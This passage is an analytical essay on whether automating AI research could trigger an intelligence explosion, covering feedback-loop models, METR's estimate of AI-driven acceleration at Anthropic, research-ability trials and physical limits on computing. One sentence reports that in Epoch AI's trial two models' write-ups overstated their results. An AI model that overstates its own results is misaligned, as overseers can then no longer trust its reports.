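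A similar problem affects the training of the final model. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in large models. If this holds generally, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could invent excellent algorithms and gain little from them. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models, and might have found different ones if chips had been scarce.

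Tadepalli's simulations count only the computing power that runs the artificial researchers and leave out both kinds of bottleneck. This omission makes an explosion look more likely than it would if experiments also slowed progress.

### Feedback through chips and money

The calculations so far have assumed a fixed supply of chips. If the supply instead grows at a steady rate, growth in AI efficiency also becomes steady in the case that fizzled out. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, efficiency ends up growing about four times as fast as computing power, so 5% more computing power each year gives a little over 20% more efficiency. If computing power grows in step with efficiency, because AI also helps to design and pay for the chips, the exponent of A rises from 0.85 to 1.45 and growth becomes singular. Two feedback loops can therefore cause an explosion together even if neither could do so alone.

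Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research fields. Progress in one field makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent it as long as automation advanced fast enough. The result depends on the AI trends continuing.

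Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements, but ranking chip technology above software fits the high returns that Bloom and colleagues' chip data imply. The software loop can run fastest but, on these estimates, is the least likely to sustain acceleration.

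In a review of the wider literature, the economists Trammell and Korinek emphasize physical production even more. If machines could do all the work of making goods, including more machines, economic growth would increase dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone.

Every loop that involves chips depends on someone paying for them. In November 2026 the economist John Quiggin republished a sceptical review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, with a new introduction about the AI boom. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asks how much more computation people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price halves and they buy twice as much, the elasticity of demand is 1 and spending stays the same. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half and computing takes up more of the economy. If they buy only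 one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter.

Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has barely changed. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, he expects it to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and have little effect on most others. Investors would then lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He thinks the second outcome is a little more plausible at present.

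Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. The recent surge in spending on AI chips therefore reflects what investors expect more than what customers will buy, and is weak evidence that demand is much more elastic than that. Investors can keep the loop going for some years, but not indefinitely unless customers eventually pay.

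### Looking for a singularity in economic statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) proposes a way to test these ideas on the economy as a whole. He defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year, so nothing has to become infinite. Production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information technology. In his analysis, if information technology can readily replace these other inputs, its share of the economy grows and so does the overall growth rate. If it can't, even rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy.

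For growth to become explosive, the substitution has to happen in production. If people only spent a growing share of their income on computing services, the economy's growth rate would approach that of computing but never exceed it. Production has a feedback loop, because information technology helps to make more information technology. Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital improves by 10% a year and can replace labour with an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rose extremely fast, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

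He then looked for signs of this process in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Found? | Date if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Unclear | none |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | none |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | none |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes | more than a century away |
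| Industries outside information technology show hidden productivity gains | No | none |

The clearest evidence against a singularity was productivity growth, which peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus's last test addressed the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of free apps and better devices. If those devices were making other businesses much more productive, the gains would appear in those businesses' output, and he found no broad sign of them. He also found that, among 89 categories of consumer spending going back to 1929, those with rapidly falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1% a year.

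The two dates are less convincing. Nordhaus got them by extending past trends, but in his own model capital accumulates faster and faster, so the trends should speed up. His figures for information technology's share of capital also end in 2012, long before the boom in AI data centres.

Nordhaus's productivity test would probably still come out negative, judging by one recent survey, though a full update would need the same series for the years since. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ivan Yotzov and others that surveyed more than 5,000 executives about the effects of AI. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

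A feedback loop inside AI companies could become strong well before it affected national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful across the economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first. Nordhaus's tests would not detect that acceleration until other industries began to benefit from it.

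## How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for that feedback loop. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 5 November 2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research.

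### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on METR's estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers and the growth of computing power for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis.

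The main evidence that METR could publish is the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around that figure understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR settled on a factor of about 2 and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

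Published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn, but the rise may not reflect a further acceleration. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, as thezvi notes, and its report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. Three of these models finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports.

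METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. Compute contributes to progress every year, but its growth didn't speed up enough to explain why progress did. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI raised its pace to 1.9 times, an increase of about 60%.

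That 80% figure has much weaker support than the finding about computing power. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence on what has driven it since. A new training technique can also speed up progress without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason step by step.

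For now, AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

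Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public has to rely on one index and METR's word. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, which is a reasonable worry.

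The report also covers only one company. FutureSearch points out that Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model does not list the model as having reached either of the company's warning thresholds, one for automating AI research and the other for accelerating it.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling overall progress requires a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

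Progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms also takes experiments, which need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase in labour, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

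AI then has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than it used to. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, researchers may need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. That speedup would be more useful than ten times the staff, since extra people duplicate each other's work.

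The same reasoning works in reverse. Cotra's figures imply that better algorithms account for half to two-thirds of ordinary progress. The immediate effect of speeding up researchers is then as follows.

| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2–1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5–1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1–2.4 times |
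| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2–2.6 times |

Each row is a published estimate, and the third is Cotra's own. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, and that its AI-written code was somewhat worse than human-written code in late 2025. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate of the productivity gain was a factor of 4, which the company also thought a bit high. By October, employees were reporting a factor of about 12 in informal polls, twice what they had reported a few months earlier.

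The 12 is close to Cotra's 10, but the agreement adds little. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. The table gives more reason for confidence about the overall pace, because its estimates of the gain to researchers differ by a factor of six, but the overall speeds they imply differ by a factor of only about two.

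Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* made a similar calculation and reached a much lower figure, estimating that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The essay follows the same steps as Cotra, so most of the difference comes from the starting estimate of how much AI was helping people.

METR's result also bears on whether thinking can replace experiments. With the elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier table on research labour, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. That is less than the 2.5 to 3 times Cotra considers likely. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, an elasticity as low as 0.5 looks improbable, unless AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment.

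### Three trials with different results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested that last possibility by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power, so it needed less than half as much for the same result. They found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

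If work at an AI company resembled these tasks, the saving would be equivalent to having 2.3 times the computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments were equally important, that alone would make research about 1.5 times as productive. But eight tasks are a small sample, and recruited experts may know a problem less well than a company's own staff, who can spend months on it.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published the same month, looks far less favourable. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method,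 so their results are weak evidence of inventiveness.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues had set an even more open task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer each question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both.

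This design avoids two weaknesses of the usual tests. The agents couldn't have read the answers in their training data, and the judges had thought hard about the same question. But two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which discusses the two cases, argues that most evidence for rapid automation comes from narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

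All three results can be correct because the tests have different standards. An AI can pass Jaffe and Sherburn's test by reaching an answer more cheaply than a person. To pass the other two, it has to match a good human idea, and a competent attempt that misses the idea earns little or no credit. The tests also used different models. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that did worst in Epoch AI's trial, and if efficiency doubles every three months, even a three-month gap between models matters.

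Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar distinction about work within the company. Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it lags well behind them in choosing goals. Choosing well is also hard to measure. Researchers at Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the task is to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. They estimate that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, and the models did worse. But before discussing the proposals with each other, the human raters agreed no better than chance.

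Poor results from AI working alone are also compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. Suppose a project takes a researcher one week to conceive and nine weeks to carry out, and AI cuts the nine weeks to four. The project now takes five weeks instead of ten, so research goes twice as fast. The same AI working alone would do four weeks of excellent engineering on an idea not worth pursuing. Thorstad's limit would eventually cap this speed-up, because each project would still take a week to conceive even if AI carried out every experiment instantly.

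### A faster pace or a stronger loop

If the pace of AI research doubles, the cause could be a single improvement in research tools or the early stage of a feedback loop that strengthens with each round. The two can look much the same over one year.

In the economists' model of research, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, a single improvement in tools speeds up progress only temporarily. If better algorithms have been tripling the efficiency of AI every year, and a new tool makes researchers ten times as productive but never improves again, algorithmic progress immediately becomes four times as fast. It then slows because the easy ideas run out sooner, falling to 1.5 times its original speed after a year and 1.2 times after two. The technology ends up permanently about 20 months ahead of where it would have been. Over the first year, algorithmic progress averages 2.2 times its usual speed, which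 someone could easily mistake for the start of an explosion.

In a loop, by contrast, each gain in capability makes researchers more productive, which brings a further gain. The strength of the loop is the size of that further gain as a fraction of the first. With a strength of 0.5, each gain is half the previous one, as in Chalmers's dwindling series, and the gains add up to about twice the original one. With a strength of 1, the gains never dwindle and growth can sustain itself. Once all the rounds have taken effect, the pace is as follows.

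| Strength of the loop | Pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. That is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale, which would make progress 11% to 25% faster. METR's report, published two months later, suggests a stronger loop. If AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without it, the strength is about 0.4. The low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, gives about 0.2, so Naam's estimate is just compatible with it. The high end, a speed-up of 3, gives about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a strength of 0.6, since they put the gain in research productivity at 9% a point and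 the threshold at 15%.

All of these values are below 1, but they hold only if the loop has settled down, and it may not have. A loop whose strength had recently passed 1 would also produce a doubling on its way to something faster. The strength could also rise if AI began to choose good research questions, or fall if computing power for experiments ran short.

Some signs suggest that AI's help is still growing. The Indian Express reports that, according to METR, AI's contribution to the acceleration has grown over time, which a single new tool wouldn't explain. METR also says it might be underestimating the acceleration, citing evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further. The efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured was doubling every three months. But the public index gives only one average for the year since October 2025, which can't show whether the pace was still rising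 at the end of that period.

Cotra's point about easier ideas running out suggests a way to test whether AI's help is growing. If Anthropic's staff and computing power keep growing only at their old rates, even a pace that stays at double the old one would show that AI was helping more each month. A return towards the old pace would point to a one-off gain. Cotra describes superintelligence within a year as the naive extrapolation if the acceleration compounds, but nobody outside the company can yet check whether it does.

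### Why forecasters still disagree

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that METR's findings were their biggest new piece of evidence.

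Ege Erdil, who led the study of chess programs that found returns to research of 0.83, expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Whether AI progress compounds matters more to these forecasts than how far AI still has to go, though disagreement about the latter could also explain why they differ. Suppose full automation is 28 years away at the pace of progress before October 2025. If progress stays at its present pace, which is twice as fast, full automation takes 14 years and arrives in 2040, matching Erdil's median. If the pace instead doubles every year from its present level, full automation takes less than three and a half years. If it were only ten years away at the earlier pace, it would arrive nine years sooner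 in the first case but only about fifteen months sooner in the second.

So the forecasters disagree mainly about whether AI's help with research will keep growing faster than the research gets harder. For that to happen, AI has to help with the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, as well as with experiments that people have already specified. Before METR's report appeared, Jack Clark of Anthropic, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), gave at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028.

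Expert judgement is most useful when the experts have seen evidence that others haven't. METR's staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the field's dependence on computing power, but they changed their view considerably after seeing the redacted evidence. That change is itself evidence, though much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations, and some disagreement remained within the team.

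The same estimate can also be described in different ways. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The wording matters because one of Anthropic's own warning thresholds is progress at double the old pace, with AI as the plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

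Judgements from people who work with AI every day need even more care. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected to the small sample in a staff survey, how the company framed the questions and the coarse answers they allowed. METR also cited its own research showing that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. A researcher can tell that a week's coding now takes an afternoon, but can't observe how quickly the whole company would have progressed without AI.

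The forecasts that move together are not independent evidence, because they share sources. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR, METR's public case relies on Anthropic's index, and Cotra's calculation starts from METR's doubling. If the index exaggerates recent progress, all of them are too high for the same reason.

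## Physical and practical limits on information technology

Physical limits constrain the computers that run AI, however much AI comes to help with research. Some of these limits are close to present technology, while others are too far away to matter much this century. Counting how many more doublings each limit allows makes them comparable.

### The energy cost of a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so if a memory cell could have held a 0 or a 1 and now certainly holds a 0, the lost information must have gone somewhere. It usually goes into the random motion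 of nearby molecules, which is heat.

Present chips use far more energy than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient conventional silicon chips could become. Reliable switching takes ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum, and the wires between transistors use energy too. Charging and discharging a wire 240 nanometres long at today's 0.7 volts takes about 8,000 times the minimum. The paper's central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 207 times that of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. That leaves room for 7.7 doublings of efficiency, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 5 to 10.

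Ho and colleagues converted the H100's 16-bit performance to four bits by assuming that an operation with a quarter as many bits uses a sixteenth of the energy. Real chips don't save that much. Nvidia's specifications for the newer Blackwell Ultra imply about 1.1 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule, which would leave nearly nine doublings of efficiency before silicon reaches the central estimate. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for AI chips and their predecessors, that happens in the 2040s.

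The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can get. An H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running one for five years takes roughly $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free and as efficient as silicon allows, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much computing, or 11 more doublings. Any further gain would require cheaper electricity.

Landauer's minimum is much further away. Ho and colleagues think a four-bit operation needs at least about 30 transistor switches. If each switch erased one bit using the minimum energy, the operation would use about half a million times less energy than it does on an H100, equivalent to 19 doublings of energy efficiency.

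Even that limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which of the three went in. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its output to undo the step. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which come through unchanged. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps can carry out any computation.

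In principle, a computer could perform any amount of computation with almost no energy. In practice, it would still make errors, and erasing each wrong bit uses at least Landauer's minimum energy. Reversible circuits also save energy largely by switching slowly, so it takes more of them to match a conventional chip's speed. Engineers have built working reversible circuits, but Ho and colleagues left them out of their estimate because using them would require a substantial hardware redesign.

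### How fast a kilogram can compute

Energy limits speed as well as efficiency. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer with that much energy can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise this maximum, because each component then runs proportionately slower.

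Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits. He compared the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Nobody could use this as a design, but its speed is the upper limit for any one-kilogram computer.

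Lloyd puts the limit for a less fanciful computer, which would store one bit on each atomic nucleus, at about 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers this to 10^39 if the machine works through its steps in sequence. It also argues that gravity lowers the exploding litre's limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a billion for sequential work, which removes 10 and 30 doublings respectively.

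An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, it performs about 1.5 × 10^19 elementary steps per second. If the chip and its housing weigh one kilogram, this rate is 69 doublings short of Lloyd's nuclear computer and 105 short of his absolute limit. If the assumed weight is off by a factor of two, each figure changes by one doubling.

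Such a machine would have trouble moving its data long before it reached those speeds. Reading 10^23 bits through a single connection at a trillion bits a second would take more than 3,000 years.

### Radio, fibre and the speed of light

Communication has much less room left. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel can carry at most

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second without errors, where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A 20-megahertz radio channel whose signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 200 megabits a second. Doubling the transmitter's power adds only 20 megabits. Doubling the capacity through power alone would take about 1,000 times as much. Engineers have therefore mostly looked for more spectrum, added antennas or reused the same frequencies in smaller areas.

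Optical fibre has far more bandwidth, about 10 terahertz in the bands that long-distance amplifiers handle well. With both polarisations of light and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, which is generous for an ocean crossing, the formula gives about 130 terabits a second. More power doesn't help much, because intense light distorts itself in the glass. The MAREA and Anjana cables both carry 20 terabits a second per fibre pair, so each pair has fewer than three doublings left. Operators can add fibres, but then cost rises along with capacity.

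With unlimited bandwidth, Shannon's formula also gives a minimum energy of kT ln 2 for sending a bit, the same as Landauer's minimum for erasing one.

Delay is the measure closest to its physical limit. Light in ordinary fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so cables that carried it at full vacuum speed along the same routes would deliver messages only about 1.5 times as fast. Distance also matters inside computers. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100. A processor with a faster clock must keep its data closer or do more work while it waits.

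| Quantity | Limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a message over a long cable | Speed of light | 0.6 |
| Data through one pair of fibres | Shannon, with the assumptions above | 2.7 |
| Operations per joule | Conventional silicon | 7.7 |
| Operations per joule | Landauer, without reversible computing | 19 |
| Steps per second in a kilogram | One bit per atomic nucleus | 69 |
| Steps per second in a kilogram | All mass used as energy | 105 |

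### What a distant ceiling permits

Any of these limits rules out an infinite value, but a ceiling 40 doublings away would still allow growth by a factor of a trillion. At two years per doubling, that growth would take 80 years. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, the same growth would take just under four years.

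That pattern would break down well before the ceiling. The fortieth doubling would have to happen in about a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels only 34 kilometres in that time, so news of one improvement couldn't cross a country before the next was due. If the doublings instead sped up in the same way until each took a month, and then stayed at that pace, forty of them would still take less than seven years. With a minimum of one year per doubling, they would take 41 years. When the ceiling is this far away, the time needed to reach it depends much more on the shortest achievable doubling time than on the ceiling's exact height.

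The nearer limits leave less room for growth. Silicon has 7.7 doublings of efficiency left, which would take 15 years at two years each, or nearly four years if the first took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before. Either way, computing would end up about 200 times as efficient, and further growth would have to come from more chips, a different kind of hardware or better algorithms.

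### A proven limit on one algorithm

Algorithms have limits too, though mathematicians have proved few strong ones. A major exception, from November 2026, concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in modern AI.

The method taught in school for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81, and by 2024 later researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected it to reach 2 eventually, which is the lowest possible value because the answer contains n² numbers.

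In October OpenAI released a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, re-proved it in a more general setting and explained the idea. Two polynomials with ten coefficients each can be multiplied using 19 multiplications, instead of the 100 needed to multiply every pair of coefficients, by evaluating both polynomials at 19 points, multiplying the values at each point and reconstructing the answer from the results. The new method builds matrix multiplication out of this faster way of multiplying polynomials. Amanov and colleagues also showed that no other combination of the method's components can do better than 9/4, which left open whether a different method could.

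OpenAI's November proof closed that gap. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the argument. A method with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to repeatedly compress certain networks, which test whether all the entries in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4. The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted.

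Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes a trillion multiplications by the school method, and no method can take fewer than 500 million. Better algorithms can therefore reduce the count by at most a factor of 2,000, or about 11 doublings. Some other matrix shapes leave almost no room for further improvement. Amanov and colleagues show that an n²-by-n matrix and an n-by-n² matrix can be multiplied in barely more than n⁴ operations, and the product has n⁴ entries.

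The theorem is weak evidence about how fast AI software can improve. It applies to exact products of arbitrary matrices, not to approximate answers, matrices made mostly of zeros, or models that reach the same result with fewer or smaller matrices. Much past progress in AI algorithms has come from changing what the computer calculates. No known theorem gives the minimum computing power needed for a given level of intelligence.

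The faster method does not speed up today's chips either. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) points out that the exponent describes what happens as matrices become infinitely large. At ordinary sizes, constant factors, memory access, parallel processing and hardware design also determine the speed.

### How long each step takes

How quickly technology approaches its limits depends on how long it takes to build and test things. Ord's rough estimates for several feedback loops in AI range from seconds for redesigning a scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) to decades for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits onto chips today. Recent projects provide examples between these extremes.

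| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of lithography | Extreme ultraviolet, from first images to mass production around 2019 | over 30 years |
| A chip factory | TSMC's first plant in Arizona, from groundbreaking in 2021 to volume production in late 2024 | 3.5 years |
| A power supply | Planned restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island, announced in 2024 for 2027 | about 3 years |
| A data centre | First buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, June 2024 to September 2025 | 15 months |
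| Pretraining a leading model | Ord's rough figure | months |
| A research project | Time allowed to the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial | 6 days |
| A change to a scaffold | Ord's rough figure | seconds |

AI can shorten the design work in any of these steps, and perhaps some of the paperwork. It has much less effect on the time needed to pour concrete, install machines and get parts. If a new generation of chips takes a year to design and two years to bring into production, designing it instantly would reduce the total from three years to two. Designing better chips for an existing factory is faster, though each batch still takes months to make. Robots could eventually speed up construction, but they would have to be built first.

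Training is easier to speed up. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a three-month training run could finish in one month. But developers can also use the saving to train a more capable model for the full three months, which doesn't reduce the generation time. Eth and Davidson describe a process in which AI repeatedly shortens the training of its own successors, but Ord expects even this process to reach a minimum generation time. Experiments can also have a minimum duration, because some results appear only after a long run or after people have used a product for a while.

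The fastest loops also change the least. Ord thinks an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would make some gains and then stall, because the underlying model stays the same. Very fast growth could last for long only if the slower loops also sped up, or if enough chips already existed for better software to exploit for years.

### Money and places to build

That stock of chips has been growing mainly because companies spend more on it, and spending is limited too. Epoch AI's figures imply that spending on AI chips grew about 2.7-fold a year between early 2023 and late 2025. If it ever reached 1% of world output and kept growing at that rate, it would exceed all of world output in under five years. Spending could double at most 6.6 times from 1%, which is fewer doublings than silicon has left, and investors would surely stop well before the last one.

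Some financial strain is already visible. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps rising steeply. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

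Companies also need places to build data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A local ban usually sends a project elsewhere instead of ending it, so this opposition probably delays construction more than it limits the total amount built. AI could do little to shorten the delay, because that depends on persuading people.

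### Which ceiling would come first

Ord lists six ceilings that could end an intelligence explosion. The lowest is set by the system that starts the explosion, because its flaws might prevent it from improving itself very far. The next is training data, because written text leaves out much of what people know, such as physical skills and the context of a particular workplace. The limits of neural networks as a kind of algorithm and of silicon as a kind of hardware come after that.

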